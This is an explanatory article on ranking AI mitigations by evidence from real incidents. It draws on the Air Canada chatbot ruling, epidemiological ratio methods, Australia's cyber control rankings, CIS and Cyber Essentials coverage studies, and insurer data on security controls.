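# Ranking AI safety mitigations by evidence from real incidents

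## What would it mean to rank AI mitigations by evidence from incidents?

An AI mitigation is a measure that makes harm from an AI system less likely or less severe. For example, a company might test a chatbot before launch, keep logs, limit what it can do without approval, or have an employee check its answers before customers see them. In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) collected 831 proposed mitigations from 13 documents. No organisation can adopt them all at once, and one with a small budget needs to know which to adopt first.

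The Australian government ranked its recommended cyber security defences partly by what investigators had seen in real intrusions. A similar ranking of AI mitigations would start from records of AI systems going wrong. Its main readers would be deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in their own work or service, rather than developers, the organisations that build the models. For example, an airline that puts a chatbot on its website is a deployer, whoever built the chatbot, and it decides who checks the answers.

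### One wrong answer about a fare

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the site's chatbot, passengers who had already travelled could still claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada's actual policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate and put the loss at 650.88 Canadian dollars.

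This was an AI incident in the strict sense because an AI system played a part in actual harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, now uses the definition from Perset and Aranda (2024), *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*. It covers harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. Financial loss counts as harm to property, so a few hundred dollars of airfare qualifies.

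A hazard is a situation that could lead to harm, such as the same chatbot before any customer has asked the question it answers wrongly. A near miss is an event that almost did harm. Moffatt also called Air Canada on the day of the first booking to ask how large the discount would be. If the representative had mentioned in time that the airline refuses claims after travel, the chatbot's mistake would have done no harm and the episode would have been a near miss.

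Sources disagree about whether near misses are incidents or hazards. Perset and Aranda classify them as hazards. The AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely on news reports, counts "near harm" as an incident, and *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) gives the example of Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) also uses "incident" for both harms and near misses.

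The narrower sense of "incident", which excludes near misses, is safer for a ranking. When a human reviewer catches a wrong answer before it reaches the customer, that is a near miss, but it also shows that the mitigation worked. If a dataset counted every such catch as an incident "with human review in place", review would look worse the more errors it caught. Near misses are still worth recording in a separate column.

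### Three grounds for putting one measure above another

People often confuse three different claims about a mitigation: that experts recommend it, that it would have stopped 45% of past incidents, and that organisations that use it have fewer incidents.

Suppose an airline can afford only one measure to prevent a repeat of the Moffatt case. It could ask chatbot experts which to choose. Expert judgement is quick to get, and there is little other evidence about harms that have not happened yet. Good experts also consider how a measure would work. For example, a chatbot that can only quote the current policy page cannot invent a refund rule. But expert opinion cannot show that a measure has ever prevented harm, and agreement among experts is weak evidence if they have all read the same guidance.

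Coverage is the share of past incidents that a given measure would have stopped, as judged by an analyst who reads them one by one. If the analyst judges that a measure would have stopped 45 incidents out of 100, its coverage is 45%. The figure works best as an upper limit on how much a measure could have helped. A measure that bears on 3 incidents in 100 does nothing about the other 97, so low coverage can be enough to keep it off the top of a list of general-purpose measures. High coverage is a much weaker reason to put a measure at the top, because the analyst is guessing at what would have happened.

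The Air Canada case shows how that guess can go wrong. The chatbot's answer linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, which stated the correct rule. Moffatt relied on the chatbot anyway, and the tribunal found that reasonable. Linking every answer to the official policy would therefore not have saved Moffatt the money, although it looks like a measure that would have.

Two mitigations may also cover the same incidents. If each covers the same half of all incidents, a deployer who already uses one gains nothing by adding the other.

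The remaining ground for ranking a measure is a comparison of incident rates between deployers that have it and deployers that don't. Only this kind of evidence bears directly on effectiveness, meaning how much a measure lowers the rate or severity of incidents among those who adopt it. It is also hard to get and easy to misread. For example, large firms may be more likely both to employ reviewers and to run chatbots busy enough to produce incidents, and review would then look harmful when firm size is the real cause. Comparing firms of similar size reduces this confounding. Assigning the measure at random works much better, and a deployer with enough traffic could do that by sending a random half of its chats through review.

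### Why a list of failures gives no rate

A researcher could sort all customer-service chatbot deployments in use over a year by whether they had human review and whether they had an incident.

| | Human review | No human review |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | a | b |
| No incident | c | d |

Two standard measures come out of this table, and Kerr, Greenland and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and reporting odds ratios as rate-ratio estimates in case-control studies*, derive both from it:

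Risk ratio = [a ÷ (a + c)] ÷ [b ÷ (b + d)]

Odds ratio = (a ÷ b) ÷ (c ÷ d) = ad ÷ bc

The risk ratio is the share of reviewed deployments that had an incident, divided by the same share among unreviewed ones. A value of 0.5 means that reviewed deployments had incidents half as often, and a value above 1 means that they had incidents more often. The odds ratio is the odds that a deployment with an incident was reviewed, divided by the same odds for a deployment without one. It is the natural measure for a case-control study, in which researchers collect cases (here, deployments with an incident), find similar non-cases, and check what each group had in place. The two ratios are nearly equal when incidents are rare, because deployments with an incident are then far outnumbered by those without one, in both the reviewed and unreviewed groups.

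An incident database can fill in the top row at best. It doesn't record deployments where nothing went wrong, so c and d are missing and neither ratio can be calculated.

Imagine a file of 100 incidents in which human review was in place in 60. One reader concludes that review usually fails. Another concludes that review would have prevented the other 40. Neither conclusion follows, because everything depends on how common review is among deployments in general. If 80% of all deployments have it, the ratio of the odds is (60/40) ÷ (80/20) = 0.375, which suggests that review protects. If only 40% have it, the ratio is (60/40) ÷ (40/60) = 2.25, which suggests the reverse. The incident file is identical in both cases. With an invented total of 10,000 deployments, the rates look like this:

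| | 80% of deployments have review | 40% of deployments have review |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents with review | 60 in 8,000 (0.75%) | 60 in 4,000 (1.5%) |
| Incidents without review | 40 in 2,000 (2%) | 40 in 6,000 (0.67%) |
| Ratio of the two rates | 0.375 | 2.25 |

The type of ratio depends on which deployments a survey covers. Because the 80% and the 40% describe all deployments, including those that had incidents, 0.375 and 2.25 are exact risk ratios as well as ratios of odds. Kerr and colleagues explain that comparing cases with the whole population they came from yields the risk ratio, even when incidents are not rare. A survey of only incident-free deployments would yield ordinary odds ratios, which are 0.370 and 2.27 with these numbers.

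An incident file is enough to estimate a measure's risk ratio if we also know the share of all deployments that have the measure. Yada (2017), in *Method to estimate relative risk using exposed proportion and case group data*, tested this on a model city of 100,000 people, 30% of them exposed to a chemical that triples the risk of a disease. A group of 320 patients, 180 of them exposed, and a random sample of 1,000 residents, 300 of them exposed, gave (180/140) × (700/300) = 3.00, the true value. Treating the patients and 328 healthy people as the whole population gave 1.72. Adding a few hundred success stories to an incident file and computing rates from the mixture is the same calculation as this second one.

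With 100 incidents and a random survey of 1,000 deployments, Yada's formula for the margin of error gives a 95% interval of 0.24 to 0.58 around the estimate of 0.375. With 10 incidents in the same proportions, the interval is 0.10 to 1.34, which is too wide to show whether the mitigation protects or harms.

### The same sum in vaccine monitoring

Epidemiologists use this shortcut, called the screening method, to estimate vaccine effectiveness. They subtract the ratio from 1, which would give human review an effectiveness of 62.5% in the first version of the example and minus 125% in the second. Germany's public health institute published such estimates for COVID-19 vaccines from July 2021 to March 2023. Perumal, Schönfeld and Wichmann (2024) describe the experience as positive overall in *Application of the screening method for estimating COVID-19 vaccine effectiveness*.

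They also report that after most compulsory testing ended in summer 2022, vaccinated people kept testing themselves more often than unvaccinated people did. More of their infections were therefore recorded, and the vaccines' apparent effectiveness against symptomatic illness dropped sharply. The institute stopped publishing that figure and concentrated on severe disease, because hospitals tested every patient they admitted. Something similar seems likely with AI, because human reviewers look for mistakes, which makes mistakes more likely to be recorded in deployments that have reviewers. Perumal and colleagues advise using the results as "rough guidance only".

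The method also becomes unstable when nearly everyone has adopted the measure. Cohen, Taylor and colleagues (2012), in *An Assessment of the Screening Method to Evaluate Vaccine Effectiveness*, applied it to a childhood pneumococcal vaccine that randomised trials had already shown to work. As uptake in the United States rose from 38% to 97%, the yearly estimates of effectiveness against all pneumococcal disease ranged from 70% to minus 240%. When uptake is that high, small differences in the data can change the estimate greatly. If 97% of AI deployments had some basic safeguard, finding it in 96% of incidents would give a risk ratio of 0.74, and finding it in 99% would give 3.06.

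### What a ranking needs

A ranking by measured results needs comparable incidents, a record of the mitigations in place, a denominator, and a measure of harm and cost.

Making incidents comparable partly means counting only the outcomes a measure is meant to prevent. When Cohen and colleagues counted only disease caused by the seven strains in the vaccine, the yearly estimates stayed between 62% and 97%. Likewise, an analyst evaluating the review of chatbot answers should count false answers but not deepfake scams. The analyst also has to decide what counts as one incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsettled whether a failure that recurs is one incident or many, and the choice can change the count greatly. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched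 the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024, each about one person's suicide, and 12 for 2025. They estimated that the 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 such conversations.

The "60 out of 100" in the example came from a record of the mitigations in place, which real incident files rarely contain. The AI Incident Database's entry for the Moffatt case, *Incident 639*, names Air Canada as developer and deployer and Moffatt as the person harmed, and classifies the problem as false or misleading information. It has no field for safeguards. The tribunal's decision adds little, because Air Canada gave no information about the nature of its chatbot, not even whether it used a language model or scripted replies. Actions taken after an incident can't replace this record either.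 *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) includes instructions for extracting mitigations from news reports, but they cover only responses to an incident, including apologies and statements of intent.

The denominator of an incident rate is the number of deployments, users or conversations in which an incident could have happened. Mengesha and colleagues point out that without it, a rising incident count may reflect more reporting, more use of AI, or more harm per use. They add that for most kinds of AI harm, figures on deployment and use do not exist or are not public. A survey of deployers could show what share of them have a given mitigation, which would be enough to estimate a risk ratio but not the rate itself, because the rate requires the total.

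A deployer with a budget needs that rate, the size of the harm and the price of the measure. In the favourable version of the example, review is associated with a fall in yearly risk from 2% to 0.75%. If review causes the whole difference, it prevents one incident a year for every 80 deployments. Air Canada had to pay Moffatt $812.02, including interest and fees. At that price per incident, review is worth about $10 a year to each deployer, far less than a reviewer's wages. A chatbot that talks to suicidal users could have the same risk ratio, but the harm there would be serious enough to easily justify those wages.

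## How were cyber controls ranked from real intrusions?

Australia's list of cyber defences rates each measure's effectiveness and cost, which is roughly what a deployer with a small budget needs. The country's electronic intelligence agency, the Defence Signals Directorate (now the Australian Signals Directorate), first published the list in February 2010. The agency also helps government departments protect their networks. The October 2012 edition, *Strategies to Mitigate Targeted Cyber Intrusions*, ranks 35 mitigations, which cyber security specialists call controls.

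The ranking drew on the Directorate staff's experience of responding to serious incidents and of testing government networks by looking for weaknesses and trying to break in as an attacker would. The staff revised the order for 2012 after a new analysis of incidents across the Australian government. The list includes no formula for turning incidents and test results into ranks, so the order probably depended heavily on expert judgement.

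### Three stages and 35 controls

The list deals with targeted intrusions, in which someone sets out to steal information from a particular organisation. In a companion volume, the Defence Signals Directorate divided such an intrusion into three stages:

1. **Code execution.** The attacker picks an employee and sends a convincing email with a malicious attachment or link, or plants malicious code on a website the employee visits. The code runs on the employee's computer and gives the attacker remote control of it, with access to whatever the employee can open.
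2. **Network propagation.** The attacker uses stolen passwords and unrepaired software flaws to move to other computers in search of sensitive files. This can go quickly when many computers share one administrator password.
3. **Data exfiltration.** The attacker compresses and encrypts the files and sends them out, often from a single computer and over connections that the organisation's firewall allows.

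For each control, the Directorate rated overall effectiveness as essential, excellent, good or average. It also rated how much users would resist the control and what it would cost to set up and maintain. Further columns indicate whether the control prevents or detects intrusions and whether it helps at each stage. Eight of the 35 rows, in shortened wording, look like this:

| 2012 rank (2011 rank) | Control | Effectiveness | User resistance | Upfront cost | Upkeep | Helps at stages 1 / 2 / 3 |
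|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (4) | Let only approved programs run | Essential | Medium | High | Medium | Yes / yes / yes |
| 2 (1) | Patch applications | Essential | Low | High | High | Yes / possibly / no |
| 3 (2) | Patch operating systems | Essential | Low | Medium | Medium | Yes / possibly / possibly |
| 4 (3) | Limit administrator privileges | Essential | Medium | Medium | Low | Possibly / yes / possibly |
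| 5 (17) | Disable local administrator accounts | Excellent | Low | Medium | Low | No / yes / no |
| 6 (16) | Multi-factor authentication | Excellent | Medium | High | Medium | No / yes / no |
| 19 (7) | Block spoofed emails | Excellent | Low | Low | Low | Yes / no / no |
| 20 (8) | User education | Good | Medium | High | Medium | Possibly / no / no |

Patching software means installing its maker's security fixes. Multi-factor authentication requires proof of identity beyond the password, such as a code from a physical token. Spoofed emails have a forged sender address.

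The rank reflects effectiveness, not value for money. Blocking spoofed emails is rated "excellent" and has low costs of every kind, yet it ranks 19th, while the top-ranked control is expensive to set up. An organisation with little money had to weigh effectiveness against cost itself, and because the costs are described only in words, it could not calculate how much protection it would get per dollar.

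The same four controls led the list in 2011 and 2012, in a different order. The controls ranked 5th to 8th in 2012 had all been between 13th and 17th a year earlier, and the four they displaced fell to 11th, 14th, 19th and 20th. The four that rose all help at the second stage, when an intruder moves through the network, and none of the displaced four does. Perhaps the Directorate had seen more intruders get past the first computer, but the list doesn't include reasons for individual changes in rank.

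The Directorate recommended the four leading controls, known as the Top 4, as a package. Suppose an employee opens a malicious PDF. If the PDF reader is up to date, it may no longer have the flaw that the file exploits. If the flaw is too new for a patch, the attacker's program may still fail to start because it isn't on the approved list. If it does start, the attacker has only an ordinary user's rights, which makes the rest of the network harder to reach. The companion volume calls the package the "sweet spot", meaning a large gain in security for a relatively small investment. It recommends starting with the employees attackers are most likely to target, such as senior executives and system administrators.

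### What "at least 85%" measured

According to the Defence Signals Directorate, at least 85% of the intrusions it responded to in 2011 used unsophisticated techniques that the Top 4 would have mitigated if implemented together. The agency made this judgment in hindsight.

The figure covers only attacks on Australian networks that someone noticed and the agency handled. It does not measure a fall in incidents after agencies adopted the Top 4. It also can't be divided among the four controls, so it doesn't support ranking approved-program lists above patching.

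Coverage, the share of past intrusions that controls would have stopped, can differ widely from the fall in intrusions after agencies adopt them. In an invented example, the Top 4 would have stopped 85 of a year's 100 intrusions, so their coverage is 85%, and every agency then adopts them. If the attackers behind those 85 give up, the next year has 15 intrusions, a fall of 85%. If 40 of them return with a better technique and succeed, it has 55, a fall of 45%.

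The wording of the claim also changed. The Australian Signals Directorate's *'Top 4' strategies to mitigate targeted cyber intrusions*, a later guide for government agencies, says the Top 4 "will mitigate at least 85% of the intrusion techniques" that the agency's operations centre responds to. What had been a judgement about a share of past intrusions was now a forecast about a share of techniques. By 2017 the claim was also no longer limited to cases the agency had handled. iTnews' *Overhaul of ASD's Top 4 cyber threat strategies* says the controls mitigate over 85% of techniques used in targeted intrusions.

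The share of intrusions a control stops can be very different from the share of techniques it blocks. If 85 of 100 intrusions use the same technique and the other 15 each use a different one, a control that blocks only the common technique stops 85% of intrusions but blocks 1 of 16 techniques, or about 6%.

The Directorate published no method with the figure. The 2012 list does not state how many intrusions the figure is based on, the rule for deciding that a control would have worked, or whether a second analyst checked the results. Neither that list nor its 2017 successor includes a validation study, such as a comparison of agencies with and without the Top 4. An intelligence agency has good reasons to keep its case files secret, but outsiders cannot check the figure without them.

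The agency did offer testimony. The companion volume describes government agencies that adopted the Top 4 and saw their networks become "defendable". In the 2017 edition, the Australian Signals Directorate reported that its guidance had mitigated attempts by a foreign intelligence service to compromise Australian organisations. Such reports are some evidence because they come from people who investigate intrusions for a living, but without numbers, nobody can tell how often the controls failed.

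Even so, the Attorney-General's Department cited the coverage estimate as its reason for revising the Protective Security Policy Framework, the Australian government's security rules, to make the Top 4 mandatory for government agencies.

### From ranks to the Essential Eight

In 2017 the agency expanded the Top 4 into the Essential Eight by adding multi-factor authentication, regular backups, restrictions on macros (small programs inside Microsoft Office documents), and "user application hardening", which means switching off risky features in browsers and other everyday software. iTnews reported at the time that the four additions were not yet mandatory.

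The Australian Signals Directorate promoted several of these controls because attackers' behavior had changed. It gave macros their own entry because malicious macros had become common. It raised multi-factor authentication, which had ranked 16th in 2011 and sixth in 2012, to "essential" because of widespread password theft and abuse of remote access.

Backups rose for another reason, which is that the agency widened the set of incidents it ranked against. The 2012 list of 35 controls left them out because it was about stolen information, and a backup does not stop a thief from copying a file. The 2017 edition also covered ransomware, which locks up an organisation's data until it pays, and a good backup can let the organisation recover that data without paying. Backups were as useful in 2012 as in 2017. A ranking of AI mitigations would depend just as much on whether the incidents it used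 were mostly wrong answers, deepfake scams or leaked data.

The agency also removed the numerical ranks in 2017, explaining that some readers had misinterpreted them. It did not say how. An obvious mistake would be to implement the controls strictly in rank order, assuming that number 6 always does more good than number 14, whatever the threat and whatever is already in place.

The replacement was a suggested order for each threat, alongside effectiveness ratings that now ran from "essential" to "limited". For intruders who steal data, the order starts with the essential controls that keep malicious software from running. For ransomware, it starts with backups. For employees who steal data, it starts with controlling USB sticks and other removable storage. That control ranked 29th in 2012 and is rated "very good" in the 2017 edition, two grades below "essential", so an organisation working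 down a single list would have reached it late.

### How many agencies have the controls

Recommendations based on incidents help only if organisations follow them. The agency measures adoption with a maturity model with levels from 0 to 3, and since July 2022 the government has required its non-corporate entities, which include departments, to reach level 2 on all eight controls. *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2025) reports that 22% of entities had reached level 2 overall, compared with 15% in 2024 and 25% in 2023. The 2025 report relies mainly on a survey that 180 government entities answered.

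An entity's overall level is the level of its weakest control, which partly explains the low total. For individual controls, the share of entities at level 2 or above ranged from 34% for multi-factor authentication to 81% for macro restrictions. Old technology is also an obstacle, and 59% of entities said it had affected their ability to implement the Essential Eight.

The dip after 2023 came mostly from a stricter standard. In November 2023 the agency raised the requirements for level 2, and multi-factor authentication now had to resist phishing, which uses fake messages or websites to trick people into giving up their login details. The share of entities at level 2 for that control fell from 54% in 2023 to 23% in 2024. Some had been relying on weaker methods, such as security questions. Recording only whether an AI deployment has human review would create the same problem, since a reviewer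 who reads every answer and one who glances at a weekly sample would both count as a yes.

In principle, the agency could now test its own list by comparing incident rates at different maturity levels. It knows from the survey which entities have which controls, and it also receives incident reports from them, of which it responded to 408 in the 2024–25 financial year. The posture report contains no such comparison, and the incident data has large gaps. Only 35% of entities said they reported to the agency at least half of the incidents they observed, though many of the unreported incidents may have been too minor to require a report.

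The Australian Signals Directorate is replacing the Essential Eight with *ASD Essentials*, a framework it launched on 15 October 2026, with separate chapters for office IT, industrial systems and cloud services. The agency is keeping both frameworks online during the transition, and existing legal obligations stand until regulators change them. According to Information Age's *ASD overhauls Essential Eight with new cyber framework* (2026), organisations get more freedom in how they achieve each security outcome, and receive separate maturity ratings for different parts of their operations. That may suit them better than a fixed checklist, but it will probably make them harder to compare, because two organisations can meet the same goal with different controls.

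### Coverage without case files

Many of the actions in the new Australian framework correspond to entries in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques run by the American non-profit MITRE. With this catalogue, an analyst can list the techniques used in common attacks and check which controls work against each one, without needing secret case files.

The best-known example comes from the Center for Internet Security (2021), an American non-profit that publishes the CIS Controls, a set of 18 controls divided into 153 "safeguards". Its Community Defense Model measures how much of ATT&CK they cover. *CIS Community Defense Model v1.0 for CIS Controls v7.1* explains the steps. The Center took five important attack types from Verizon's annual report on data breaches and other sources: web application hacking, misuse of access by insiders, malware, ransomware and targeted intrusions. For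 each type, it listed the ATT&CK techniques that the attack requires. It then matched the mitigations that ATT&CK gives for each technique with its own safeguards.

For version 2.0, released in September 2021, the Center for Internet Security made the matching finer by including sub-techniques, and it counted only the techniques and sub-techniques that a safeguard can mitigate or detect. It reported in *CIS Introduces v2.0 of the CIS Community Defense Model* that Implementation Group 1, the basic group of safeguards, defends against 77% of the techniques in the five attack types, and that all the safeguards together defend against 91%. The full set covers about 86% of ATT&CK as a whole.

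Real incidents play a smaller part here than in the Australian list. They helped the Center decide which attack types to study, but its community sorted the safeguards into groups, including the basic one, by difficulty and cost, according to a Center explanation quoted by Inside Cybersecurity. The 77% came afterwards, as a check on whether the cheap and easy measures also covered enough. An AI shortlist could sensibly start the same way, but the percentage can't show that a basic safeguard prevents more harm than one the Center left for later.

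The share of techniques blocked can also make a set of controls look better or worse than it is. For example, an attack might have three stages, with four techniques that would work at each stage. A set of controls that blocks only the four techniques at the second stage covers 4 of the 12 techniques, or 33%, but the attack always fails. A set that blocks three of the four techniques at every stage covers 75%, but an attacker who finds the remaining technique at each stage always succeeds.

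### Two hundred flaws and four small firms

The British government's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies organisations that have five basic controls: firewalls, secure configuration, access control, malware protection and patching. *Basic Cyber Hygiene* (Such, Ciholas and colleagues, 2019) examined how much these controls cover, starting with 200 software flaws drawn at random from the 10,488 that a public database had recorded over two years. The researchers also studied the networks of four small and medium-sized firms, in finance, scientific services, web development and hospitality, by reviewing their systems and interviewing staff.

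Of the 200 flaws, 137 affected at least one of the firms. Two researchers, working independently, then judged what would happen to each flaw if the firm had the five controls:

| Outcome with the five controls | Flaws | Share of the 137 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully mitigated | 95 | 69.3% |
| Partly mitigated | 40 | 29.2% |
| Not mitigated | 2 | 1.5% |

The first two rows add up to 98.5%. The four firms were real businesses, although *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024), a review of research on security controls, describes them as hypothetical. The researchers had to imagine the controls working in those firms. The study used two independent judges and published a verdict on every flaw, which makes it much more open than the exercise behind the Australian 85% figure, and another team could repeat it.

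The 98.5% figure still greatly overstates protection. Of the 40 partly mitigated flaws, 38 were waiting for a patch from the software or hardware maker, so the firm remained at least partly exposed to 28% of the relevant flaws until those patches were released.

Patching contributed more than any other control in Such and colleagues' results, but they also assumed that firms install patches correctly and on time. Many organisations fail to do this. Even in the Australian government, where the rules are mandatory for many entities, only 56% of entities surveyed in 2025 had reached level 2 for patching applications.

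The 2024 review adds that real attackers look for the flaws that give the most access for the least effort, rather than choosing at random, and that only about 5% of known flaws are ever exploited. If that share held among the 137 relevant flaws, attackers would use about seven. The controls would at least partly cover all seven if neither of the two unmitigated flaws were among them, but only five, or 71%, if both were. A random sample of flaws can't distinguish these cases, however carefully two judges assess it. Attackers can also switch to flaws that the controls miss, which a fixed sample doesn't capture.

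Many attacks involve no software flaw. Such and colleagues studied only flaws that an attacker can exploit remotely with common tools, and left out phishing, insiders and advanced targeted attacks. Access control ranked last among the five controls, but it might do much better against an employee misusing an account.

People who cite the number can leave out these limits. In a later evaluation of the scheme, the UK government cited an earlier report on this work as evidence that the controls are effective, saying they mitigated 99% of internet-based vulnerabilities. This figure doesn't measure whether certified firms suffer fewer attacks, which researchers have tried to determine from insurance claims.

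### Why the top two may not be the best two

Even perfect coverage judgements would not make a simple ranking safe to follow from the top down. Take ten past intrusions and three controls, and assume that an analyst knows exactly which control would have stopped which intrusion:

| Control | Intrusions it would have stopped | Total | Added if A is already in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 6 | 6 | – |
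| B | 1 to 5 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 7 to 9 | 3 | 3 |

When the controls are ranked individually, the order is A, B, C. An organisation that can afford only two controls and chooses A and B stops six intrusions, the same number as with A alone. A and C together stop nine. B and C stop eight, so even the pair without A stops more than the top two. None of the three controls stops intrusion 10.

A better procedure is to choose the control with the highest coverage, remove the intrusions it stops, and rank the other controls by how many of the remaining intrusions they stop. Here that gives A and then C. This usually works well, but it can miss the best combination. Suppose control D stops intrusions 3 to 8, E stops 1 to 5, and F stops 6 to 10. D has the highest coverage, with six, and adding either E or F brings the total to eight, but E and F together stop all ten.

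Checking every combination avoids this problem and takes a computer almost no time, since a list of 35 controls contains only 52,360 different sets of four. Getting the data is harder, because the analyst needs to know which controls would have stopped each intrusion. Without the case-by-case judgements behind a published total such as "at least 85%", nobody outside the Australian agency can check whether another four controls would have stopped more of the intrusions, or whether three would have done nearly as well.

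Prices can also change which controls an organisation should buy. If A costs as much as B and C together, an organisation with just enough money for either option would stop eight intrusions by buying B and C, but only six by buying A.

Overlapping controls can be useful because one may stop an intrusion when another fails. If each control works 80% of the time and failures are independent, A and B together stop 5.6 of the ten intrusions on average, compared with 4.8 for A alone. A and C together stop more, 7.2 on average. Adding B to A stops more intrusions than adding C only when each control works less than 40% of the time.

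## Do organisations that adopt the top-ranked cyber controls suffer fewer incidents?

Organisations with the controls that agencies recommend generally report fewer incidents than those without them. Most of the evidence comes from insurance claims. It doesn't show how much of the difference the controls caused, because organisations with good controls also differ in other ways.

The best-known ranking of this kind is Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023). Marsh McLennan is a large insurance broker that arranges cover between companies and insurers. It knows which controls its clients have and which clients had no incident, so it can calculate a risk ratio, which can't be done from an incident database alone.

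### How the broker calculated signal strength

The study began with the Marsh Cyber Self-Assessment, a questionnaire with hundreds of questions about a client's security. The clients were in the United States and Canada, according to Computer Weekly's *Prioritise automated hardening over traditional cyber controls, says report*. Marsh McLennan looked at nine of the 12 groups of controls that insurers care most about. It left out backups, incident response planning and supplier risk because it wanted controls that make incidents less frequent, not just less costly.

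The analysts then turned every answer into a yes or a no. For questions with several options, they set a minimum for a yes. For example, one question about managing devices counted as a yes only if the client chose "75% to 100%".

Next they matched the answers with a year of events, from November 2020 to November 2021. An event was either a paid claim or a "notice of circumstance", in which a client tells its insurer about something that might lead to a claim but has caused no insured loss. For each control, they calculated:

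Signal strength = P(event | no control) ÷ P(event | control)

P(event | no control) is the share of firms without the control that had an event. If 12% of firms without a control had an event and 6% of firms with it did, the signal strength is 2. Signal strength is the inverse of a risk ratio, so higher is better. A value below 1 means that a larger share of firms with the control had an event.

Marsh McLennan calculated each control's signal strength separately, without accounting for a firm's other controls. Hardening (locking down the settings of computers and software) scored 5.58, and managing administrator rights scored 2.92. Many of the firms that lack one of these controls also lack the other, so adopting both does not make a firm 16 times safer, as multiplying the scores would suggest.

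Marsh McLennan also published the share of firms that had each control and an overall event rate of 9.6%. Together these figures imply the event rates below. The last column shows how uncertain each signal strength would be if the study had covered 1,000 firms. The 1,000 is invented, since the company did not publish the real number.

| Control | Firms with it | Event rate without it | Event rate with it | Signal strength | 95% interval for 1,000 firms |
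|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools that enforce secure settings (hardening) | 96% | 45% | 8% | 5.58 | 3.7–8.3 |
| Managing administrator rights on staff computers | 35% | 12% | 4% | 2.92 | 1.7–5.0 |
| Advanced endpoint security | 82% | 18% | 8% | 2.23 | 1.5–3.3 |
| Security monitoring centre | 88% | 18% | 8% | 2.19 | 1.4–3.4 |
| Aiming to patch high-severity flaws within 7 days | 24% | 11% | 5% | 2.19 | 1.2–3.9 |
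| Yearly phishing tests for staff | 89% | 16% | 9% | 1.76 | 1.1–2.9 |
| Opening email attachments in isolation first | 75% | 13% | 8% | 1.56 | 1.0–2.3 |

Endpoint security monitors laptops, workstations and servers for signs of an attack. With 1,000 firms, the intervals for the controls ranked second to fifth would overlap so much that their order would mean little.

### The 4% of firms without hardening

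The top result depends on a small group of firms, because 96% answered yes to the question about hardening, leaving 4% to compare them with.

Suppose 960 of 1,000 firms have hardening and their event rate is 2%, which is about 19 events. A signal strength of 5.58 then implies a rate of 11% among the other 40 firms, which is 4 or 5 events. The 95% interval for the signal strength runs from roughly 2 to 15. One event more or less among the 40 firms changes the signal strength by 1.25, so it is 5 with 4 events and 6.25 with 5.

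At the study's overall rate of 9.6%, the small group would have about 18 events and the interval would narrow to the 3.7 to 8.3 shown in the table. A rate near 2% is closer to what an insurer sees when it counts only claims. Coalition's was 1.54% in 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026). On either assumption, chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, but the 5.58 is much less exact than it looks.

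Other differences between the firms are a bigger problem than chance. If the published figures all describe the same firms, 45% of those without hardening had an event within a year. The question was whether a firm's configuration tools, such as the group policies built into Windows networks, enforce and restore security settings. A firm that answered "no" may have hardly any IT staff and probably neglects other things too, so the 5.58 could be measuring the combined effect of everything it neglects.

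A high signal strength also doesn't mean that wider adoption of a control would prevent many events, because most firms may already have it. If every signal strength reflected cause and effect, and all firms without hardening adopted it, they would prevent about 15 events a year per 1,000 firms, because few firms lack it. The equivalent figures are 53 for managing administrator rights and 46 for patching high-severity flaws within a week. The ranking is useful to the rare firm without hardening, but a government writing advice for all firms might do better to start with administrator rights.

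### What separate comparisons hide

Aiming to patch high-severity flaws within a week had a signal strength of 2.19, but doing the same for critical flaws had only 1.57, even though critical flaws are more severe. Computer Weekly suggested that a week is often too slow for critical flaws because attackers exploit them sooner.

A simpler explanation is that the two questions divide the same firms differently. If every firm that patches high-severity flaws within a week does the same for critical ones, there are three groups, and the published figures imply these event rates:

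| Flaws the firm aims to patch within a week | Share of firms | Event rate |
|---|---|---|
| Critical and high-severity | 24% | 5.0% |
| Critical only | 29% | 9.7% |
| Neither | 47% | 11.9% |

The firms with the most ambitious patching targets have the fewest events. Patching critical flaws gets a low score because the firms that answered "yes" include both these firms and others that do the minimum. The pattern is consistent with faster patching preventing intrusions, but it would also appear if well-run firms tended to set stricter targets and had fewer events for other reasons.

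Differences between industries can make a control appear to reduce incidents even if it has no effect. In Marsh McLennan's data, 18.8% of education organisations had an event, compared with 7.0% of manufacturers. Advanced endpoint security was in place at 63% of the education organisations and 83% of the manufacturers. In a sample of 1,000 organisations of each kind, if endpoint security had no effect, the event rate would still be 15.1% among those without it and 12.1% among those with it, because education organisations make up a larger share of those without it. The resulting signal strength would be 1.25. The study reported a much higher figure, 2.23, but industry is only one of the differences it did not correct for.

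Marsh McLennan (2023) announced the results as a "direct link" between controls and reduced risk, but in the study itself the company used the more accurate word "correlation".

### The 2025 ranking

Marsh McLennan repeated the exercise in 2025 with questionnaires from thousands of organisations. Those that regularly rehearse their incident response were 13% less likely to have a material cyber event (*Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control*, 2025). This was surprising because incident response planning prepares a firm for what to do after a breach.

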